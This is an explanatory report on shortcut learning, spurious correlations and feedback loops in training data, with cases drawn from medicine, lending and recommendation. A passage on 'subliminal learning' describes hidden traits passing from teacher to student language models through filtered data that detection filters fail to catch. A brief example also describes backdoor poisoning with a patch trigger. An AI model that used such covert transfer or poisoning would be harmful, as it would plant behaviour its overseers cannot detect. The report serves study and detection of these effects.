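# Unintended evidence in learned representations and the interpretability checks that detect it

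## What counts as unintended evidence

Machine-learning models learn to make predictions from examples, and sometimes they get the answers right by using evidence their makers did not intend them to use. A program that seems to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays may mostly be recognising which hospital took the picture. Researchers study how such evidence gets into the data, why models use it, and whether interpretability methods (tools for finding out what a model's outputs depend on) can detect it. The problem is older than computers, and the field's usual example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

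Clever Hans was a horse that Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, exhibited around Germany in the early 1900s. By tapping a hoof, Hans appeared to add, spell, read the calendar and name musical notes, and in 1904 a commission of thirteen people found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1907), then varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present could see the card. He was also right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner, but only 6% of the time when blinders blocked his view.

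Hans was watching the questioner's head. People bent forward slightly to look at his hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they expected, their heads jerked up so slightly that onlookers almost never noticed, and he stopped. To confirm this, Pfungst asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

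Most of Hans's public answers were correct. The mistake was concluding from them that he could do arithmetic. "He can add" and "he watches people's heads" predict the same taps whenever the questioner knows the sum, so no number of ordinary demonstrations could have separated the two explanations.

### The basic terms

Each example in a model's training data has an input, such as a photograph, and a label, which is the answer the model should give ("cow"). Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. This report mainly covers neural networks, which compute their output in layers. The list of numbers that a layer produces for an input is a representation of that input. A property is encoded in the representation if someone can recover it from those numbers, even if the model's output doesn't depend on it.

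Developers usually set some examples aside at random before training and later score the model on them. This held-out test catches a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but because the split is random, the held-out examples share whatever peculiarities the training examples have. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position. It had learned to classify the pictures by position, not shape.

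A cue is any property of the input that a model could use to predict the label. Shape, position and the number of white pixels are all cues here, the last because the moons were smaller. Intended evidence is the cues that the makers want the model to use, here shape. Unintended evidence is the cues that predict the label in the training data but that the makers do not want the model to use.

Steinmann and colleagues (2024) define this more formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey that tries to clarify the field's terms. A task maps a set of input features to a target feature, the label. The subset F_relevant contains the input features that count as relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A spurious correlation is any correlation between the target and an input feature outside F_relevant. The survey's running example is a classifier that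 must sort photographs into waterbirds and landbirds by the bird's appearance. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background correlates with the label, but the classifier's makers have left it out of F_relevant.

The survey calls that correlation world-induced because it exists in the world. A dataset can also contain correlations that exist nowhere else, which Steinmann and colleagues call sampling-induced. If a photographer has signed all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures, the signature predicts the label perfectly in that collection but is useless outside it. People sometimes plant such correlations on purpose. An attacker who adds a small coloured patch to some training images and labels them all "horse" can later make the model classify any image with the patch as a horse.

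A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a trained model takes a shortcut when it relies on one. For example, a bird classifier has taken a shortcut if it bases its decisions on the water in the image. Training on the same dataset might have produced a classifier that uses the bird instead.

A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes them correlate although neither causes the other. The pneumonia detector from the opening paragraph is a real case, which Geirhos and colleagues retell from a study by Zech and colleagues. Technicians placed a metal token on the patient, which showed in the corner of the image, and its position varied slightly between hospitals. Pneumonia rates also differed between hospitals, so the hospital was a confounder of the token's position and the disease. A model could use the token to estimate roughly how likely pneumonia was without using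 the lungs, and it did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. Many machine-learning papers use "confounder" loosely for the misleading cue, here the token. The causal definition is more useful, and under it confounding is only one reason a predictive cue can fail. If A causes B and B causes C, then A predicts C without a confounder, but the prediction still fails once somebody sets C directly.

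Label leakage occurs when the training data contains information that will not exist when the model has to make its prediction. For example, a railway that wants to predict which trains will be late might train a model on a table that includes the number of minutes late. That column reveals the label, and it will be empty for tomorrow's trains. Leakage can also spoil the held-out test, for instance when scans of one patient appear in both the training and test sets and the model recognises the patient. A leaked cue is usually a mistake in assembling the data, and most people who saw it would agree that it had to be removed, whereas spurious correlations are often harder to agree about.

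### Reliance and the spurious score

A model relies on a cue if changing that cue alone changes the model's output. The definition requires an intervention because observation can mislead. A network that uses only shape will still output "star" for most pictures with something at the top right, because that is where the stars usually are. Its output correlates with position without depending on it. Moving the star would reveal this. Staying bent over until the fourteenth tap was the same kind of test for Hans.

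Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, turned the idea into a number. They needed models whose faults they already knew, in order to see whether explanation methods could find those faults, and so they pasted artificial cues such as a hospital tag into the training images of one class. Call that class j. The spurious score is

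S = P( model assigns x-with-cue to j | x lacks the cue, and the model does not assign x to j ).

The score for class j is the share of untagged inputs, among those the model puts in some other class, that switch to class j when the tag is added. If 540 of 600 such scans switch, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues counted a model as spurious if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score stayed below 0.1 for every class and for each of the three cues they tried.

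The score is clear and easy to compute, but it has two limitations. It counts only changes of decision, so it misses a cue that makes the model much more confident without changing its decision. It also depends on the experimenter being able to add the cue without changing anything else. This is easy with a pasted tag but hard with a background, because new scenery also changes the light and the edges around the animal. It is harder still with something like a patient's age.

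### Two cues that compete

A small calculation shows why the choice of output matters. Suppose scans fall into two equally common classes, ill and healthy, and each scan has two yes/no cues. The unintended cue is a mark left by a technician, which indicates the correct class 80% of the time, and the intended cue is a shadow in the lung, which does so 75% of the time. Within each class, the two cues are independent.

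Each cue then multiplies the odds separately. The mark favours its class by 80 to 20, or 4 to 1, and the shadow favours its class by 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. When they agree, the odds are 12 to 1, or 92% confidence. When they disagree, the odds are 4 to 3 in favour of the mark's class, or 57%, so the most accurate rule always follows the mark.

| | Share of training data | Confidence in the mark's class | How often the mark's class is right on balanced data |
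|---|---|---|---|
| Mark and shadow agree | 65% | 92% | 75% |
| Mark and shadow disagree | 35% | 57% | 25% |

On held-out data of the same kind, this rule scores 80% and a rule that uses only the shadow scores 75%, so anyone who compares held-out scores will pick the first. On balanced data, where the mark is equally common in both classes and so predicts nothing, the first rule scores 50% and the shadow-only rule still scores 75%. The model also becomes overconfident, because the cases where it is 92% sure are now right only 75% of the time. These failures occur even though the rule is the best possible one for the training data.

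A standard laboratory problem uses nearly the same numbers. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) trains a model to tell 0–4 from 5–9 in a well-known collection of handwritten digits. It flips a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model relying on shape can be right only 75% of the time, and colours the images red or green so that colour matches the training labels more often than shape does. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) reuses the set-up and reports that colour disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits of input, as above. In that version, the predictor that minimises ordinary training error is wrong 90% of the time once the link between colour and label reverses.

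In the scan example, the model depends heavily on both the mark and the shadow, but a test that measures only decisions misses its reliance on the shadow. Changing the mark alone always changes the decision and changing the shadow alone never does, so the test gives the mark a spurious score of 1 and the shadow a score of 0. Yet the shadow moves the model's confidence between 57% and 92%. Changing the shadow shifts the predicted probability of illness by 35 points, compared with 49 points for the mark.

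The cut-off can also make the more worrying error of missing a model that uses the mark. Suppose the mark is right only 70% of the time. The best rule now follows the shadow whenever the cues disagree, so the mark's spurious score drops to 0 and the model would count as normal under the cut-off of 0.1. Yet the mark still moves the model's confidence between 56% and 88%. If a clinic orders further tests only above 80%, the technician's mark determines which patients with the shadow get them.

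In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) also measure reliance from decisions, but they subtract the reliance of the best possible classifier for the same data, because some use of an unwanted cue can be optimal when cues correlate. They designed this measure for shortcut cues that are less predictive than the intended cue. Applied to the first version of the scans, it would give a bias of exactly zero, because the model is the optimal classifier. A bias of zero doesn't make the model safe for patients, but it helps locate the fault, which here is in the data and would remain however much the training method improved.

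### A background that is really informative

The unintended cues so far have been obviously irrelevant, but grass can help identify a cow. Cows stand on grass more often than camels do, so a person who sees a brown blur in a meadow is right to think "cow". Geirhos and colleagues note that people, too, respond faster when an object appears in its expected surroundings, though missing context harms their answers much less than a network's.

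*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for this kind of problem, accepts context as legitimate evidence but counts a correlated background feature as harmful when it can trigger the class by itself, with no such object in the picture. A network fails this standard if it labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep, an example Geirhos and colleagues mention. The standard is a sensible minimum, but it is too permissive. A network that needs to see grass before it answers "cow" will miss a cow on the beach, yet it passes if it never mistakes an empty meadow for a cow. A background that only shifts the network's confidence, like the 70% mark, also passes.

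The classifier's purpose settles the case, if anything does. An aerial survey that counts cattle in one county's pastures can use the grass, because it will still be there next year. A system that warns drivers of cows on the road has to work where there is no grass. Steinmann and colleagues use their bird example to show that a change of purpose can even reverse which feature is spurious. If the classifier were meant to sort birds by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the correlation with the bird's appearance would be spurious, even though neither the photographs nor the birds' way of life had changed.

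### A patient's sex

Some diseases are more common in one sex, so a diagnostic model that uses the patient's sex may be using a genuine risk factor, or it may be reproducing errors in past diagnoses. Suppose 9% of the men and 6% of the women in a set of records have been diagnosed with a disease. The disease could be 50% more common in men, or it could affect 10% of both sexes, with doctors recognising 90% of cases in men but only 60% in women. The relationship between sex and diagnosis in the records is the same either way, so a model trained on them will rate women as lower risk. In the first case this makes the model more accurate about who is ill, and in the second it repeats the doctors' oversight. The next section discusses such traces of earlier decisions in data.

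Telling these worlds apart requires knowing how the labels were produced, which the records alone cannot show. Even if men do have the disease more often, the model's makers may still have good reason to exclude sex. If the model's job is to report what the scan shows to a doctor who already allows for the patient's sex, a model that also uses sex leads the doctor to count it twice, turning a risk ratio of 1.5 into one above 2. If the model screens patients with no doctor involved, it should use sex too. Intervention offers little help with either question, because nobody can change the sex of a chest X-ray while holding the rest of the chest fixed.

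### Who decides

Unintended evidence could be defined by a property of the data. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, where the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks during training but not during deployment. The technician's mark fits this definition because it adds information about the label beyond what the shadow provides in the training scans, but not on balanced data.

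The definition has two weaknesses. First, it requires someone to choose a deployment distribution. If the clinic keeps its technicians and their habits forever, the mark stays informative and never counts as spurious. Second, the definition misses the stars and moons example. The network used position to classify those pictures, but shape completely determines the label, so position adds no information beyond shape, even during training, and doesn't count as spurious.

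Ye and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Mirage*, instead define a spurious attribute as one that is non-predictive of the label. Steinmann and colleagues object that a spurious correlation can be perfect, as with the photographer's signature, and that its strength should not affect whether it is spurious. That seems right. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, and proposes one that compares two features by how the model performs on examples where they conflict. This definition works well for the stars and moons, but it still requires someone to know which of the two features the model should follow.

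Causal structure is a more promising criterion. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, and that doesn't depend on what a model's maker wants. But whether a correlation is causal often doesn't settle whether a model should use it. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives the example of tides. The phase of the moon drives both the tidal range and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between brightness and tide is spurious. It is also stable, so a model that predicted tides from moonlight would do reasonably well. People may also object to a model that follows a correlation found across the world. Most nurses are women, but many people object to an image generator that draws only women when asked for a nurse. The bird example is perhaps the clearest evidence against the causal view, since the same causal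 diagram supports opposite verdicts depending on whether the user asks about species or habitat.

Bell and Wang also coded 287 machine-learning papers for the reasons given for calling a correlation spurious, with some papers giving more than one. In 44% of papers the reason was that the correlation would not generalise to new data, in 36% that it was not relevant to the task, in 28% that it was harmful, and in 18% that a human would not use it. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on a causal definition. These reasons can conflict. For example, a very fine texture in a scan might generalise well and help patients even though no radiologist could see it. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness reflects the developer's or user's expectations more than any property of the data. Even Adebayo and colleagues, who define a spurious signal as one with no meaningful connection to the process that generates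 the data, leave the final decision to domain experts.

Whether evidence counts as unintended therefore depends first on the purpose the makers had for the model. This makes the term less arbitrary than it may seem, because once the purpose is stated, whether a cue serves it is a factual question about causes and data. A company could try to excuse a shortcut by saying it had meant the model to work that way, but a firm that sells a pneumonia detector to new hospitals cannot make the metal token good evidence of pneumonia by declaring it intended. It can only admit that it built a hospital detector.

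Purposes have to cover cues that nobody thought of. Von Osten had no view on whether head movements should count as evidence, since he did not know he was making them. But he wanted a horse that could calculate, and that was enough to make the head movements the wrong evidence. Cases are harder when people want different things from the same system. The developer wants accuracy on a benchmark, the hospital wants it on next year's patients, and the patient wants a diagnosis that does not repeat an old oversight. Bell and Wang cite a proposal by Lopez-Paz and colleagues that several parties, including intended users, should each specify the conditions under which a model must keep working. A model could then meet one party's conditions and fail another's, because the first party accepts a cue as evidence and the second considers it a shortcut.

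## Evidence that feedback writes into the training data

A feedback signal is a pattern that earlier predictions, people's decisions or people's reactions to a model's output have left in the training data. For example, if doctors miss a disease more often in women, the missing diagnoses in their records are a feedback signal. Reactions to a model's output include users' ratings of a chatbot's answers, which developers use to train later models.

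A model in use can change the outcomes it later trains on, and its outputs can themselves become training text or labels. People's decisions can also shape the data when no model is involved. If feedback adds a cue to the inputs, such as the look of a particular scanner, someone who examines the inputs may find it. But feedback can also distort the labels while leaving the inputs exactly as the makers intended.

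### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The larger payments then push the applicant into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, uses this example to introduce performative prediction, Perdomo and colleagues' term for predictions that change the outcomes they predict. When the bank retrains its model, the data will include a default that the old model helped to cause, and it will look like any other default.

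Ordinary training assumes that the data stays the same whatever the model predicts. In performative prediction, each model has its own data distribution, the one that would arise if people used that model. A model's performative risk is its average error on that data. A model is performatively stable if retraining on that data would leave it unchanged. Stability is only weak evidence that a model is worth using. For example, if a bank charges high rates to people its model flags as likely to default, and those rates ruin exactly those people, the model can be both stable and accurate while causing many avoidable defaults.

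Fybish and Susnjak list six kinds of feedback loop, mostly following a classification by Pagan and colleagues. Several can operate at once, and a single lender could produce all of them.

| Loop | What changes | How it could happen in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The mix of people in the data | One group gets worse offers and stops applying, so the next dataset has fewer of its members |
| Individual | A person's real circumstances | A refusal closes a business, and its owner becomes a worse risk |
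| Feature | A recorded input | Each refusal lowers a credit score, which makes the next refusal more likely |
| Model | Which examples have labels | The bank sees repayments only on loans it approved |
| Outcome | The label itself | A higher interest rate causes a default |
| Adversarial | How people present themselves | Applicants learn which answers raise their score and adjust them |

The outcome loop is the hardest to notice from the inputs, because it can leave them unchanged. It can either make a prediction come true or prevent the predicted outcome. Fybish and Susnjak describe a hospital model that predicts which patients will die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction. Another model predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, and a high score leads staff to arrange follow-up care that prevents the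 readmission.

The first of these models will look more accurate as it does more harm. The readmission model will look less accurate as it prevents more readmissions, and retraining it could undo that benefit. In the new data, patients who received follow-up care would seldom be readmitted. The retrained model would therefore rate similar patients as low risk, and a hospital that trusted it might cancel the care that had been preventing readmissions.

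### Decisions in medical records

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a very similar case that involved no earlier model. In the mid-1990s, researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models, but a simpler system that produced readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

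Asthmatic patients with pneumonia really did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the care worked well. Suppose that 10% of other pneumonia patients die, and that 30% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care but only 6% die with it. For asthmatic patients, the records show only the 6% rate. That rate is a good forecast for an asthmatic patient who will get intensive care, but it is too low by a factor of five if a hospital sends the patient home because of the forecast.

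The researchers knew ways to correct the asthma error in the neural networks, but they worried because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, which could have led the networks to rate them as low risk too. The project therefore used logistic regression, which was less accurate but which people could read and correct.

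Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features. About 11% of the patients died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so people can inspect every part. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher score than a random patient who survived (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The readable model scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843 and random forests, which are harder to read, at 0.846.

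The new model had the asthma pattern too, and its curves showed others. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The dataset records blood urea as zero if nobody measured it, and the model predicted lower risk for those patients, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look well.

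An expert can repair the asthma curve by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Retraining without the asthma column would be less reliable because wheezing, another of the 46 features, could carry some of the same information.

Whether the model needs repair depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually get, so the forecast should include the effect of intensive care. Caruana also warns about sudden jumps in a risk curve at round numbers, which almost always come from human, social or policy effects. For example, if the risk of death drops at age 80, the likely explanation is a change in treatment.

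The urea test is one case where a doctor's order is informative whatever the result. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for this effect in 272 common laboratory tests, using the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated over one year in 2005–2006. For 233 of the tests (86%), the presence of an order correlated with three-year survival. For 118 of 174 tests (68%), the hour, weekday and frequency of the orders predicted survival more accurately than the results did.

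The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* explains why the timing of a test can be so informative. Hospitals collect routine blood samples in the early morning so that the results are ready for doctors' rounds. A test at another hour often means that something about the patient alarmed the staff. The review also describes a case in which researchers found a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients and mistook it for biology, when at least part of it arose because staff tested the sicker patients more often.

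A model could therefore predict death quite well from how worried the doctors were. That might help an administrator plan beds, but the doctors would learn little from it. Agniel and colleagues consider such records unsuitable for many research questions unless the analysis accounts for how hospitals work, but they also think that researchers who model those processes explicitly can learn from the records.

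Filling in missing test results doesn't fully hide which tests each patient had. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model that uses 39 blood measurements, though patients rarely have all 39 at once. A separate network estimates the missing values, but the prediction model still has partial access to the pattern of testing. The study includes control analyses that measure how much that pattern contributed.

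### Hospital decisions in an X-ray

The makers of a model can at least leave out test times, which are a column in a table. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found that traces of hospital decisions also get into images. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at a New York hospital system, about 3% of which showed a fracture. They tried to predict the fracture from the pixels alone, along with five patient traits, such as age and a recent fall, and 14 hospital process variables, such as the scanner, the department and the radiologist.

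They could predict all 20 better than chance. The AUC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority, and 0.78 for the fracture itself. A model that used only the hospital process variables, without the X-ray, detected fractures with an AUC of 0.89, higher than the 0.78 from the image.

Badgeley and colleagues built balanced test sets to find out what the image model relied on. They paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that didn't, from a patient who was as similar as possible in certain respects. A model that detects broken bones should do about as well on these pairs as on random ones.

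| What the paired X-rays had in common | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random pairs) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits | 0.67 |
| Patient traits and hospital process variables | 0.52 |

Once the pairs matched on every variable, the model performed no better than chance. A check that balanced only age and sex, the obvious variables, would have revealed almost nothing wrong.

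The study's design also made it easy for the model to fail. The training set had only 572 X-rays with a fracture, and Badgeley and colleagues shrank the images to 299 by 299 pixels, which may have blurred the fractures. They then summarised each image by the ten directions in which the network's representations varied most. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of those ten, so it isn't surprising that a classifier built on them relied on the scanner.

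Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching with a better-built model by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model had twice as many training examples, more carefully made labels and sharper images, and it first cropped each X-ray to the hip joint. The test was easier because fewer variables were available to match on, but an AUC of 0.99 is still very strong evidence that the model detected fractures. A model does not necessarily depend on hospital traces, even when the images contain many of them.

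Badgeley and colleagues also examined the concern that a doctor might count the same evidence twice. They combined the image model's score with the patient's traits as if the two were independent, roughly as a doctor would if they believed the score reflected only the bone. The AUC was 0.84, slightly lower than the 0.86 of a model that learned from the image and the traits together.

### Model outputs as training data

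Suppose a photo site trains a model to suggest tags. Some users accept the suggestions and others write their own tags, and the site later trains its next model on both. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, simulated this process. They started with human-labelled examples. In each round, they added m more human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the current model, then retrained on everything.

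They illustrate the danger with photographs of women who could be either nurses or doctors, with nothing in the picture to show which. If two-thirds are nurses, the most accurate classifier tags every photograph "nurse" and is right 67% of the time. If the site starts with 20,000 photographs and each round adds 1,000 with human tags and 4,000 with the model's tags, the share of "nurse" tags rises to 72% after one round and towards 93% in the long run. A model that tagged a random two-thirds as nurses would keep the share at 67% but would be right only 56% of the time.

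This drift comes from always choosing the more likely label, which is what most people want from a classifier. No misleading cue in the photographs causes it.

Taori and Hashimoto proved that the drift has a limit if models reproduce the proportions in their training data closely enough. Suppose each round adds m human labels and k model labels, and a newly trained model's bias, such as its share of "nurse" tags, never differs from the bias of its training data by more than e. Then, after any number of rounds, the bias differs from the original human bias by at most e × (m + k)/m. This limit is 5e if the model supplies 80% of the new labels and 2e if it supplies half. The proof assumes that people keep adding labels of the original kind, that the model doesn't influence which photographs people take, and that e doesn't grow as the data accumulates.

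In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, the outcome depended heavily on how closely the first model's predictions matched the proportions in its training labels. They trained one classifier on small images, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of "dog" predictions had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. They trained another model on photographs of activities in which the person was usually a woman. People had labelled 70% of the subjects female, but the first model predicted 90% before any feedback. The figure reached 97% after 16 rounds when people supplied a fifth of the new labels, and 95% when they supplied half. Most of the increase therefore came from the initial training. For activities with mostly male subjects, the predictions shifted towards male.

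They also trained GPT-2, a small language model, on text that earlier versions had written. When they generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, the average number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When they sampled continuations at random according to the model's probabilities, it rose only from 0.4 to 0.6.

### Traits in unrelated text

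Excess quotation marks are easy to spot, but Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, reported that a model's output can also pass on traits that don't appear in the text. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) described and repeated the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers, and trained a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it said "cat" more often than before the training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

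Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They trained most of their students with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small addition to them. If the addition was too small or too large, the students barely picked up the trait, and when they retrained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about animals. After it was trained with its usual system prompt on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure rose to 50.4% in one setting, but to only 12.9% when the researchers removed the prompt for the test. A test without the prompt could easily have missed the trait. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so these results don't settle why the effect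 was reliable there.

Cloud and colleagues argued that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs also moves it towards the teacher's traits. Schrodi and colleagues traced the signal to the few positions where teachers with different preferences would have produced different tokens (numbers or pieces of words). When they left those positions out of the training, the effect disappeared.

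A shared starting point can't explain every case. Draganov and colleagues filtered explicit mentions of a bias out of ordinary short answers, and the bias still passed between unrelated model families such as Gemma and GPT. None of the filters they tried removed it reliably. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports transfer in models that handle both images and text, where the student also picked up some of its teacher's wording. In 334 cases, the biased teacher, the biased student and an unbiased student all chose the same image. The biased student's wording was closer to the teacher's in 168 of these cases, and the unbiased student's was closer in 71.

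The bias may be easier to find in a whole dataset than in any single example. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) used data like Draganov and colleagues' and converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for an unbiased answer to the same prompt, averaged the differences, and found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary closest to that average. When the unbiased answers came from the same teacher model, those terms included one related to the bias 97% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 7%. In the more realistic case where the unbiased answers came from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%. Every answer in these datasets came from a biased teacher, and a dataset with only a few such answers would probably be harder to diagnose.

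### Where repeated retraining ends up

Taori and Hashimoto assumed that a model affects labels but not the world. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies the outcome loop, in which the model does affect the world, and asks what happens to the predictions if a company keeps retraining. His example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. It displays videos with high predictions more prominently, and people then watch them longer.

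Let f_t(x) be the prediction for video x in round t. Hardt assumes that the average watch time after deployment is

s(x) + β f_t(x).

The stable part s(x) doesn't depend on the model and might reflect the video's quality. The feedback coefficient β measures how strongly the prediction affects watch time.

The platform now retrains by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions. For each video it chooses the number a that minimises the average of (a − watch time)² + δa². The average watch time is s + βf_t, so apart from a constant this equals (a − s − βf_t)² + δa². Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 + δ)a = s + βf_t, and the new prediction is

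f_{t+1} = (s + β f_t) / (1 + δ).

The platform's choices may also change how often people see each video. This doesn't alter the formula, because the best prediction for a video doesn't depend on how often people see it, as long as every video still gets some viewers.

If the predictions settle, f_{t+1} and f_t are equal, which gives f = s/(1 + δ − β). Each round multiplies the distance from this value by β/(1 + δ), so unless retraining starts there, it converges if and only if |β| < 1 + δ. With no penalty, |β| must be below 1, so the predictions grow without limit if β is 1.5, but any penalty above 0.5 makes them settle. Such penalties are usually meant to stop a model from fitting noise, and Hardt shows that they can also control feedback.

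Two retraining steps are enough to measure the feedback. Each change in the prediction is β/(1 + δ) times the previous change, so β is (1 + δ) times the ratio of two successive changes. For example, if there is no penalty (δ = 0) and the predictions for a video are 0, 0.1 and 0.18, the changes are 0.1 and 0.08. Then β is 0.8, and the stable part, s, is 0.18 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.1. This works even if the predictions would never converge, but it requires s and β to stay the same between rounds. The formula also assumes unlimited data. With finite data, noise can dominate the ratio once the predictions have nearly settled, because the changes are tiny.

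### When feedback differs between items

If β is the same for every video, feedback does little harm to a ranking. Once the predictions settle, each one equals the video's stable part multiplied by the same number, so the best video still ranks first.

Hardt also gives the formula for feedback that varies between items, and in that case the ranking can be wrong. Suppose there is no penalty. Video A has a stable part of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5, so it settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. Video B has a stable part of 0.1 but feedback of 0.8, perhaps because the platform plays videos of its kind automatically. It settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5 and ranks above Video A, despite its smaller stable part.

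| Round, starting from predictions of 0 | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.180 |
| 4 | 0.375 | 0.295 |
| 7 | 0.397 | 0.395 |
| 8 | 0.398 | 0.416 |
| Settled value | 0.400 | 0.500 |

The order is correct for seven rounds and wrong from the eighth on, so an audit soon after launch would have found nothing wrong. The settled predictions are also perfectly accurate. The platform predicts 0.5 for video B, and people watch it for 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

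A penalty can restore the order. The settled values become 0.2/(0.5 + δ) and 0.1/(0.2 + δ), so A comes first again if δ is above 0.1. But the platform would need to know the feedback to choose the penalty, and the predictions would become too low. With δ at 0.5, people would watch each video for 1.5 times as long as predicted.

Hardt's conclusion is more reassuring than this example. He writes that if a click depends 90% on a platform's ranking and 10% on quality, repeated retraining will still settle on quality. He assumes the platform rescales its predictions to a fixed overall size in every round, which is harmless if the platform uses only their order. The predictions converge to the ranking by the stable signal, such as quality, however strong the feedback is, provided the feedback isn't negative and the starting predictions aren't exactly opposite to that signal. In the 90% case, a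 measure of the remaining error shrinks by at least a tenth each round.

The result assumes that the stable part stays the same, that watch time responds linearly to the prediction, and that the platform has enough data and a flexible enough model to find the best prediction for every video. The most important assumption is that the feedback is equally strong for every video. Hardt can relax this last condition, but only for feedback patterns that don't push the stable signal in a new direction. The feedback on A and B does push it in a new direction, and B would still rank first after rescaling. Real platforms probably have uneven feedback too, since they promote some kinds of content more heavily than others. A platform that stops showing its lowest-ranked videos also breaks the requirement that every video keep some viewers.

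Hardt applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on their own text. If 90% of each new training set comes from the latest model and 10% from the original human source, the difference from the human source shrinks by a tenth each round. This result assumes that the model's text has the same proportions as its training data, as it does under random sampling. It doesn't apply to a model that always picks the most likely answer, which is why the share of "nurse" tags in the earlier example kept rising even though people supplied a fifth of the new ones.

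Convergence can also be extremely slow. If developers keep all the old data and a fifth of each new batch comes from humans, reducing the difference tenfold eventually takes about 100,000 times as many rounds.

### Labels that contain the feedback

Suppose the video model uses only the picture, sound and subject, as its makers intended. It will still rank B above A, because the watch times it learned from already include the effect of promotion. An attribution map, which scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output, could correctly highlight only the videos' content. Adding a watermark or changing the upload time would not change the prediction, and there would be no unintended cue to balance. If the feedback is in the labels, inspecting the inputs alone can't show that a model hasn't learned it.

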